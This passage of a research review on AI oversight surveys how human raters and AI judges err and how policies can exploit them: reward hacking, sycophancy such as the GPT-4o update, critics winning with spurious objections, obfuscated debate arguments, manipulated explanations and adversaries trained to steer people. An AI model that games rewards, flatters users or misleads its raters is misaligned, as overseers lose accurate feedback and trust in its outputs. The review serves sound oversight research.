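| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | None (−0.2) |
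| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | None detectable (1.4) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

Where the critic helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For training, reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to produce more like it.

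Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Greater solving ability alone was not enough, as the programming pair with the widest gap in that ability gained nothing. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge checked less once the critic had spoken and summarised the objection as if it were testimony. Because they studied only five pairs, the researchers offer these two conditions as a hypothesis, but developers could test both before relying on a critic.

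Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in this experiment, but they helped the weakened judge in Google DeepMind's study. The two results are compatible, since a rebuttal might add little to a single verdict but still change what the debaters learn over thousands of verdicts. A more serious difference between the studies is that an untrained critic has not learned which arguments mislead the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton cite similar training experiments by Wells and colleagues in which the policy became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

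### Helping and combining human raters

Both experiments used AI judges. For pipelines that use people, UK AISI treats the problem as mechanism design, which means choosing rules for collecting and combining judgements so that the result is better than the individual judgements. Its agenda is mostly questions, such as whether giving raters more time to reflect would help enough to justify collecting fewer ratings. On discussion between raters, UK AISI cites evidence of a large effect on a group's accuracy, but also earlier human debates that dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language.

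Developers could weight votes by confidence, giving less weight to a rater's more doubtful choices or to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. If raters err independently and their stated confidence c is accurate, the best weight for a vote is ln(c/(1 − c)). Suppose two raters are 55% sure that an answer is good and a third is 90% sure that it is bad. The first two votes get a weight of 0.2 each and the third gets 2.2, so the group rejects the answer. The rule backfires when an answer makes raters confident in a wrong judgment, because it gives the most weight to those who are most confident.

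The most detailed results concern fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid participants to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would reach a correct majority about 90% of the time, so the raters evidently tended to misjudge the same sentences.

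An AI fact-checker with a search engine scored 87.7%, better than the human majority. It also gave a confidence level based on how often 50 attempts at the same sentence agreed. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The combination reached 89.3% over the whole set, better than either alone. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result slightly, but the combination also beat the AI at a range of other cut-offs.

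They then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, had already warned that an assistant can raise overall accuracy while making raters worse on the cases the assistant gets wrong. This happened when raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict together. Only a list of search results and quotations, with no verdict, clearly raised individual raters' average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who saw the AI argue both sides did no better than raters without help, and may have ignored the arguments.

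Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority vote of raters who saw the quotations raised accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of the gain, because Jain and colleagues compared this result with unassisted ratings from their earliest round, and people who had practised the task since then could take part in the later one. In a third round, the accuracy of unassisted individuals had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. A repair that helps new raters can stop working for the same people weeks or months later.

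Nobody had trained a policy to write those 1,918 sentences so that they would pass. A policy trained against this pipeline might learn to make false claims that the AI fact-checker accepts with high confidence, and people would then never see those claims.

### Fresh ratings during training

A third group of researchers thinks that refitting the reward model on new ratings during training already fixes much of the problem. Each new batch of ratings covers what the policy is currently writing, and the reward model only has to be accurate about that, not about every possible output.

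*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that corrective feedback of this kind helps, but questions whether it is enough. Part of the dispute is about how many ratings are needed. A modest number will do if the reward model generalizes from each correction, but people may not be able to keep up if it needs to be corrected on every trick separately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimates the benefit. Let d measure how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, and let k be the number of rounds of fresh ratings, spaced evenly along the way. The predicted true score is

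R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

where α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The term −β log d is the harm from pushing too far against one reward model. Fresh ratings add βd log k, so going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and it takes two more rounds to add the same amount again. They do nothing about errors that α captures, such as those that arise because the highest scores are partly luck. The formula also assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round.

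A later paper, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also reports diminishing returns from repeated rounds of training. After one round, true scores fell below zero when the policy moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, each with new labels for 1,000 instructions, scores stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and every design left some overoptimisation. Refitting the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was safer than continuing to train it, because policies that had already learned to exploit a reward model were hard to correct.

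Both studies used a reward model in place of human raters, so they test only whether new ratings can correct a trained reward model that predicts the raters' judgements badly. The model of preferences described earlier shows why new ratings don't correct the raters' own mistakes. Suppose a reward model gives a flawed answer a two-point lead over a sound one, but raters prefer the flawed answer only 20% of the time. Refitting on enough new ratings puts the flawed answer 1.39 points behind, since σ(−1.39) is 0.2. If the flaw fools raters, and they prefer the flawed answer 80% of the time, refitting gives it a lead of 1.39 points. Collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of that lead more precise.

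OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on fresh thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI thinks that several changes together weakened the reward that had been holding this behavior in check, and that the users' ratings probably made it worse by favoring it. Users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

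Raters can also miss a fault because they see only one answer at a time. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories, each against a reward model built from human preferences. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A rater who reads only one reply has no reason to object to "Okay" as an opening.

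Their remedy was to have a separate language model read 32 of the policy's outputs every five training steps, look for patterns that the reward model seemed to favour, and write a penalty for each. An LLM judge then applied the penalties, so the reward became the reward model's score minus half a point for every penalty an output triggered. Quality, as measured by outside benchmarks, held up better:

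| Task | Reward model alone: peak | Reward model alone: late in training | With penalties: peak | With penalties: late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the patterns they had discovered. This did not prevent reward hacking, and adding penalties still gave better results than using the retrained model alone. Their method is a repair, but it searches for errors continuously while the policy trains. It finds only what the language model recognises as a fault, so it could still miss errors that people and AI models share.

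### What each side concedes

People who design better rating processes need to know which errors to design against. In the Codenames experiment, *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* found that each technique covered a different set of flaws, and that critiques did not cover bias. Irving's protocol needs a value for ε on the questions that trained debaters ask. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a word limit after watching the critic exploit the judge's preference for length. They could confirm the damage because they had the true answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to stop grading most outputs directly and instead set the rules of debate, audit the results and improve the protocol.

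Greenblatt and Shlegeris present the audit as one step in a cycle of testing and repair. An audit that finds a weakness gives developers a reason to distrust the ratings, and perhaps to hold back a model, but it doesn't improve the ratings. The adversary's successes also don't settle which repair to choose. If raters keep approving false claims that sound well sourced, the fact-checking results suggest showing them quotations without a verdict. But the quotations stopped helping once raters had practised, so the auditors would have to test this repair on their own raters.

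## Are raters' errors shared and predictable?

An adversarial policy can only learn to exploit errors that recur. If a rater approves a wrong answer because of a momentary lapse, the next rater will probably reject a similar one, so the policy never learns to produce that kind of answer. The value of an audit therefore depends on how often different people make the same mistake about the same kind of output.

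### Error, disagreement and noise

Three things can look like bias in a set of ratings. Raters may be wrong about something that has a known answer, as when most of them approve a summary that gets a date wrong. They may hold different values. Some people want blunt advice about a failing marriage and others want gentle advice, and each group would still have the same preference a month later. Or the ratings may be noisy, as when someone scores the same answer 40 on Monday and 70 on Friday for reasons unrelated to the answer.

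Raters' judgments are clearly exploitable only when they are wrong about something with a known correct answer. A policy that learns the majority's taste in advice may neglect the minority, but it hasn't fooled anyone. If the ratings are pure noise, a policy can't learn anything from them, because the reward doesn't depend on what it wrote.

Researchers can partly separate noise, error and differences in values by taking more measurements. Asking the same rater about the same output twice reveals noise, and comparing ratings with ground truth reveals error. Stable differences between raters suggest different values, but they can also come from different readings of the instructions, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will answer consistently, and they can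 disagree even if they share the same values.

### Tone, length and mostly correct answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that a confident tone hides factual errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions about style, such as writing cautiously or authoritatively, and paid crowdworkers to look for errors in 1,500 outputs. They told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then checked 300 of the outputs more carefully themselves.

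| Style of the output | Share in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Share in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the actual number rose. The 300 outputs covered five styles, with about 60 outputs each, so the exact rates are uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer opportunities for errors.

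General impressions affected factual judgements too. When Hosking and colleagues paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt, raters marked the answer down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, even though its facts had not changed. Instructions can shift these impressions. Raters who had just looked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely.

Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that people see longer summaries as better, a result that *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites. Hosking and colleagues saw the same preference until answers became repetitive. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), human judges of spoken dialogue scored +12.9% on a measure of bias towards longer responses, while the order of the responses made little difference. But longer answers often contain more information, so the preference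 is an error only where the extra text is wrong or adds nothing.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) measured errors against the standard rule that a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. They suspected that people instead pass a summary when most of it is right. They had five AI models label each sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0), then combined the labels by taking either the minimum, which follows the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A four-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.75.

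In two of four collections, human verdicts correlated more closely with the average of an AI model's labels than with the result of the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five. In the largest collection, with 20,000 summaries, the most accurate model's labels had a correlation of 0.47 with the human verdicts when averaged and 0.39 under the strict rule.

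These gaps are modest, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for actual mistakes. They took summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the collection. In a sample of them, a human reviewer confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. Some of the mismatch may come from how the collections converted different rating scales to a yes or no. Even so, it looks like a policy could learn to exploit this error, since raters are more likely to pass a false statement when the rest of the output is sound.

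### Agreement with the user

The evidence on whether raters favour answers that agree with the user has changed more since 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used for RLHF. They used GPT-4 to label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points when the others were held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

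In a second experiment, crowdworkers compared two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply corrected the user and the other agreed convincingly. Five people judged the replies to each of 266 misconceptions without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers were not the user, so the experiment tested whether they could spot a falsehood rather than whether they liked hearing their own views. Sharma and colleagues had used a reward model to pick each false reply from 4,096 attempts, so the experiment was already a partial search for misleading answers.

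Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, revised the finding by asking whether the user was right. Agreeing with a correct claim is good behavior, so a general preference for agreement proves little about raters' errors. Their AI grader judged whether users' claims were valid and scored how far each answer agreed with those claims. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

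The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
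| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree. When they differed, the answer that agreed more won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

The +23.4 for Chatbot Arena should worry a developer, because its raters favoured agreement where the grader thought the user needed correcting. Some of that gap may be legitimate disagreement, though, since whether a moral claim is invalid is partly a matter of values. The raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that pushed back.

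The preference for agreement also moved in opposite directions as the stakes of the claim went from low to high, rising from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and falling from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who judges, which examples they see and what instructions they get. This supports Greenblatt and Shlegeris's view that auditors should test each pipeline in its own setting.

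Results from experiments with live assistants are mixed too. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic assistant's answers 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to three assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, against 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it often felt it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to think it gave the most objective advice. Raters might therefore choose differently if asked to judge objectivity instead of overall preference.

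Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each participant one of four versions of the same model. In one study, 200 people discussed public policy with it, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. In a separate factual test with repeated pushback, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants still rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

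The openly sycophantic versions flattered more than the ordinary one but did not score significantly higher. Naveed and Fain's participants also never judged the factual test. They rated conversations about policy and writing, where disliking a blunt assistant is a preference rather than a mistake.

### When checking makes raters more confident

Raters with more time and better tools can still make shared errors. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always, and its accuracy was 75%. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that the model had written to help them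 check its answer.

Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Accepting every answer from the model would have scored 75%. Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose when they read it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many explained that they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

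Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But some increase in confidence is reasonable. If research exposes 20% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, a rater who is 75% confident in an answer and finds nothing wrong should raise their confidence to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or 79%. The mistake is to treat a weak check as a strong one. Experts thought that only 39% of the model's suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer when the model had got the question wrong, so the check here was weak.

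Participants also seem to have struggled with the same questions. In the statistical analysis, the log-odds they assigned to the correct answer had a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. A question one standard deviation easier than average would raise the probability assigned to the correct answer from 50% to 70%, while a person one standard deviation better than average would raise it from 50% to 57%. Some of the variation between questions presumably reflects whether the model's answer was right, which an adversary would control.

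Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the AI assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues think that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never judges the model's arguments.

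The pattern is only suggestive, since harder questions may have needed more messages. It did not appear in the task about long stories, where participants had no prior knowledge to draw on. In a new experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found no benefit from conversation with a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to it.

### Explanations and false trust

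A persuasive explanation might hide errors in the same way as a confident tone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on 125 high school graduates. Each person judged eight AI answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25, which saw different explanations, and defined false trust as

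false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted).

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

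Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations increase false trust, but by their own formula, false trust was highest with no explanation. One-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers but also many more correct ones, which lowered the false-trust ratio.

False trust depends on how often the AI is wrong. If w is the share of wrong answers, F the rate at which people accept them, and T the rate at which people accept correct ones, false trust is wF/(wF + (1 − w)T). With the one-sided argument and w = 0.5, this gives 44%. If a policy were wrong 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would be 88%. An audit is better off reporting F, the false positive rate, because it does not depend on w.

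Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could produce differences in F of up to about 14 points. The apparent harm from one-sided arguments and the apparent benefit from two-sided ones are both smaller than that. Jain and colleagues had found no benefit from showing fact-checkers both sides.

### Ratings made up on the spot

Some ratings may not reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

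In another study, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The researchers compared the scores the same person gave to two requests with the same meaning but different wording, using three such pairs. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of the 281 comparisons and differed by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person gave two wordings of a dangerous technical request scores of 100 and 0.

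Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is systematic and won't average out. The gap could also arise because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. There is also no ground truth for harm that would show which raters were right.

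Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the raters' inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks, and demographic and psychological measures barely predicted who would be inconsistent. They also argue against relying on a better statistical model of noise, because a developer should discard a rating with no opinion behind it but may still learn something from an opinion that depends on wording. They leave open whether filtering raters would improve a trained model.

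A policy can exploit sensitivity to wording only if a particular wording moves most raters in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues' figures show how much individual ratings changed, but not how many people's ratings changed in the same direction. The reworded texts were also users' requests, which a policy doesn't write. Their evidence therefore supports the presence of noise more strongly than the presence of errors a policy could exploit.

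### Fatigue and shared working conditions

Working conditions could affect many raters at once. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. As the work went on, their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, a possible sign that they were labelling without much thought. The trend was clear for two of the three. Agreement between them fell most steeply in the late batches, when runs were longer. This suggests noise more than shared error, because people who make the same mistakes still agree.

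In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to check whether strain also pushes raters in a common direction. If a fraction f of judgements come from raters under strain, and strain changes their probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall probability changes by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, it changes by 3 points. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not remove this shift.

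Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters (1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1)).

Training can magnify a small shift in raters' preferences. If the probability that raters prefer one of two answers rises from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the ratings perfectly scores that answer 0.12 higher than the other. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, training then multiplies the odds of the policy writing that answer instead of the other by e^(0.12/c), where c is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With c = 0.1, the odds more than triple. The same arithmetic applies to the small effects of agreement described earlier, so a bias of a few percentage points isn't necessarily harmless.

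The proposed audit would compare raters' choices with the length of their sessions, the gaps between judgements and the share of distressing material they had recently seen. Auditors would look for drift in those choices that changes of topic, model or instructions could not explain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters yet, and most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation. One of their five predictions is that raters who have seen more distressing content increasingly prefer answers that offer unconditional validation, but only companies with individual raters' records could test it. Another is that affected models offer such validation mainly in reply to prompts about distress or loneliness. Outsiders could test that, although a company might have designed its model to respond this way.

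### Errors on outputs that no model has written

All these studies measure reactions to existing models' outputs, some of which researchers requested in a particular style. They cannot find errors that people would make only on outputs no current model produces, such as being misled by a form of argument that today's models never use. Researchers also usually have to name a feature before they can measure its effect, as Sharma and colleagues did with the 23 features they listed.

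Defenders of observational studies can reply that such studies are cheaper and safer than an audit. Bhattacharjee et al. and Zhang et al. mostly reused existing ratings, and neither had to train a deceptive model. Such studies may also have found the largest effects already. Sharma et al.'s 23 named features predicted raters' choices on held-out pairs with 71.3% accuracy, almost as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, which reached about 72%.

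That is good evidence about the answers in the dataset, but overall accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of rare features, which an adversarial policy can find and make common. Observational studies are therefore a sensible place to start and a baseline that an audit should improve on. An adversary that only rediscovers that raters favor a confident tone and agreement adds little to them.

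## Have adversaries found exploitable errors in real people?

Studies of existing ratings show that people share some errors, but not whether an adversary can find and exploit them. To test this, some researchers optimised a model against a simulation of human behaviour and then tried it on new people. Others had people or language models argue for wrong answers, or trained a model on records of what had persuaded people before.

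### Steering a choice between two squares

The clearest demonstration of the method is a game with no text, studied by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. A player chooses the left or right square 100 times, and after each choice sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. An adversary decides before each choice which squares will pay. It tries to make the player favour one square, the target, but must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game.

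Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. In each round, the network takes the player's last choice and its result, updates an internal state that summarises the game so far, and gives a probability for each square. They fitted it by minimising the total of −log p(the square the person chose), much as developers fit a reward model to raters' preferences.

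They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against it. The adversary saw the network's internal state, the round number and the rewards it had already placed, and earned a point each time the simulated player chose the target. A fixed rule enforced the budget by blocking further rewards on a square that already had 25, and forcing rewards onto a square when only just enough rounds remained to reach 25.

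Finally, 157 new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played against the trained adversary. The network made no choices, but it tracked each person's play so that the adversary could respond to it. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated player. The 50% baseline is inferred from the equal rewards, not measured in a control group.

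In simulations, the adversary placed the other square's rewards mostly in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player rarely saw them. Tactics that suited one kind of player worked badly on another. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. This adversary steered Q-learning to the target 73.4% of the time, but only 58.1% of the time when used on the network fitted to people. The adversary trained on the human data succeeded 55.2% of the time against Q-learning. An adversary trained on a poor simulation of raters may therefore be weak against the raters themselves.

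Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary against a network that simulated people, because real people respond too slowly to provide the very large number of examples that training needs. They tried 18 training configurations, with up to 900,000 iterations each, and kept the adversary that did best in simulation. However, the network had learned only from ordinary play, so it might predict badly in situations that only an adversary would create. They suggest refitting the network on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process, which they expect to work in many cases but did not try.

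They applied the same method to two other tasks:

| Task | People behind the simulation | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target |
| Pressing a key on a signal | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |

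In the key-pressing task, people saw 350 signals and had to press a key for the common signal but not for the rare one, which made up 10% of the total. The adversary controlled only the order of the signals and could not see anyone's responses. It put more of the rare signals near the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. The effect was small, at 2.2 extra errors in 350 signals, but the adversary could change very little.

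In the investment task, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send some to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. They trained another to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap.

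People differ in how easily an adversary can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analyzed the two-option and key-pressing tasks with a much smaller network and classed 36% of the subjects as resistant. A person's behavior before any manipulation predicted their susceptibility (correlation −0.60). An audit of raters should therefore report both the average rate at which they approve bad outputs and how much that rate varies between people. If a minority of very susceptible raters makes most of the errors, a majority vote may still catch those errors.

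All three tasks are a long way from rating text, since none involved reading a claim or judging its quality. In the game with squares, the adversary shaped a habit by controlling the feedback after every choice, whereas raters usually don't find out whether each judgement was right. Choosing the target also wasn't clearly a mistake, since players had seen it rewarded more often. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a simulation fitted to ordinary behavior can be good enough to train an adversary that works on new people.

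### Altering the explanation beside a text

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, applied this method to tasks closer to rating. Their participants made yes-or-no decisions with help from an AI model. In two tasks, they judged from a personal profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 or would reoffend within two years. In the other two, they judged whether a short text was biased or toxic. The AI model gave its own verdict and an explanation, which scored each word or fact by how much it had contributed to the verdict.

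Li and Yin first recorded the decisions of 272 people and fitted a small neural network for each task. The network predicted a person's decision from the item x, the AI model's verdict v and the explanation e, and was right 65% to 79% of the time. For each new item, they chose a target decision t and adjusted the scores in e to minimise

−log p(t | x, v, e),

where p is the network's estimate of how likely a person is to make the target decision. The scores also had to point, on balance, towards the AI model's actual verdict, so that the explanation did not openly contradict it. Li and Yin needed no access to the AI model itself.

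They chose targets that would make people's decisions unfair. In the toxicity task, for example, the target was "toxic" for texts that attacked white people and "not toxic" for texts that attacked black people. They then showed the altered explanations to 310 new people, and showed 603 others ordinary explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. In each task, they measured unfairness by comparing false positive and false negative rates between items about one group and items about the other.

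The altered explanations made decisions clearly less fair on at least one of these measures in three of the four tasks. The effect was clear in one text task, bias, but only marginal in the other, toxicity. Participants generally found the altered explanations as useful and transparent as the ordinary ones. In the toxicity task, however, people who saw the altered explanations trusted the AI model less than those who saw LIME explanations.

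The same simulation could also improve decisions. When Li and Yin set the target to a combined human and AI verdict that was usually more accurate than either alone, people's accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. A model of raters' errors might therefore help auditors design fixes as well as attacks.

This experiment tested AI assistance for raters, which many oversight pipelines use. It also had labels to compare the participants' decisions with, although some labels came from people who might share the participants' biases. But the adversary changed only the scores beside a text. A policy in RLHF writes the text itself, which gives it many more ways to mislead. Text is also much harder to optimise against a small network than scores are.

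### Arguing for the wrong answer

People can play the adversary too. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which two people debated a difficult physics question in front of a human judge. One argued for the right answer and the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong one. The researchers looked for ways dishonest debaters could win, changed the rules to stop them, and tried again.

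At first, dishonest debaters avoided questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Barnes and Christiano responded with a structured format in which each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim. Debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. In a question about an iceberg with air trapped inside, "the iceberg" might include the air in one step of an argument and exclude it in another. A new rule allowed cross-examination of a copy of the debater who had made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't choose a meaning to suit the attack. Another rule dealt with arguments whose claims were each true but together gave a false impression.

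Barnes and Christiano found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, long arguments for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is correct. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the error is. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is false. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks much the same to the judge, because its steps also pass inspection and the opponent can still say there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

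The UK AI Security Institute has since described the problem this way: the dishonest strategy takes little computation, but answering it can require the honest debater to solve a much harder problem. A newer debate protocol avoids this in theory if small changes in the probabilities of individual steps don't change the conclusion. Many long arguments don't meet that condition, because one false step overturns them.

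Barnes and Christiano's account gives no win rates, so it shows which kinds of argument can defeat a careful judge but not how often they do. Their process was still close to the audit loop, with repeated attacks on real people followed by repairs. Human debaters could also invent new kinds of deception, which an adversary that only adjusts numerical scores cannot do. But people are slow, and a handful of debaters may miss errors that a trained policy would find after millions of attempts.

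*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) measured deception more directly. People took an online quiz with rewards while a persuader chatted with each of them and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either a person with a financial incentive to succeed or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders for both right and wrong answers. Its arguments for right answers raised quiz takers' accuracy, and its arguments for wrong ones lowered it.

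Claude's influence faded over repeated conversations with the same person, but the human persuaders' influence did not. An audit that shows each rater only a few outputs might therefore overstate how vulnerable experienced raters are. An analysis of the messages suggests that Claude persuaded people partly by expressing more conviction than the human persuaders, which fits the earlier evidence on confident tone. Nobody had optimised Claude against the quiz takers, so a trained adversary might be more persuasive.

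### Selecting the most persuasive adviser

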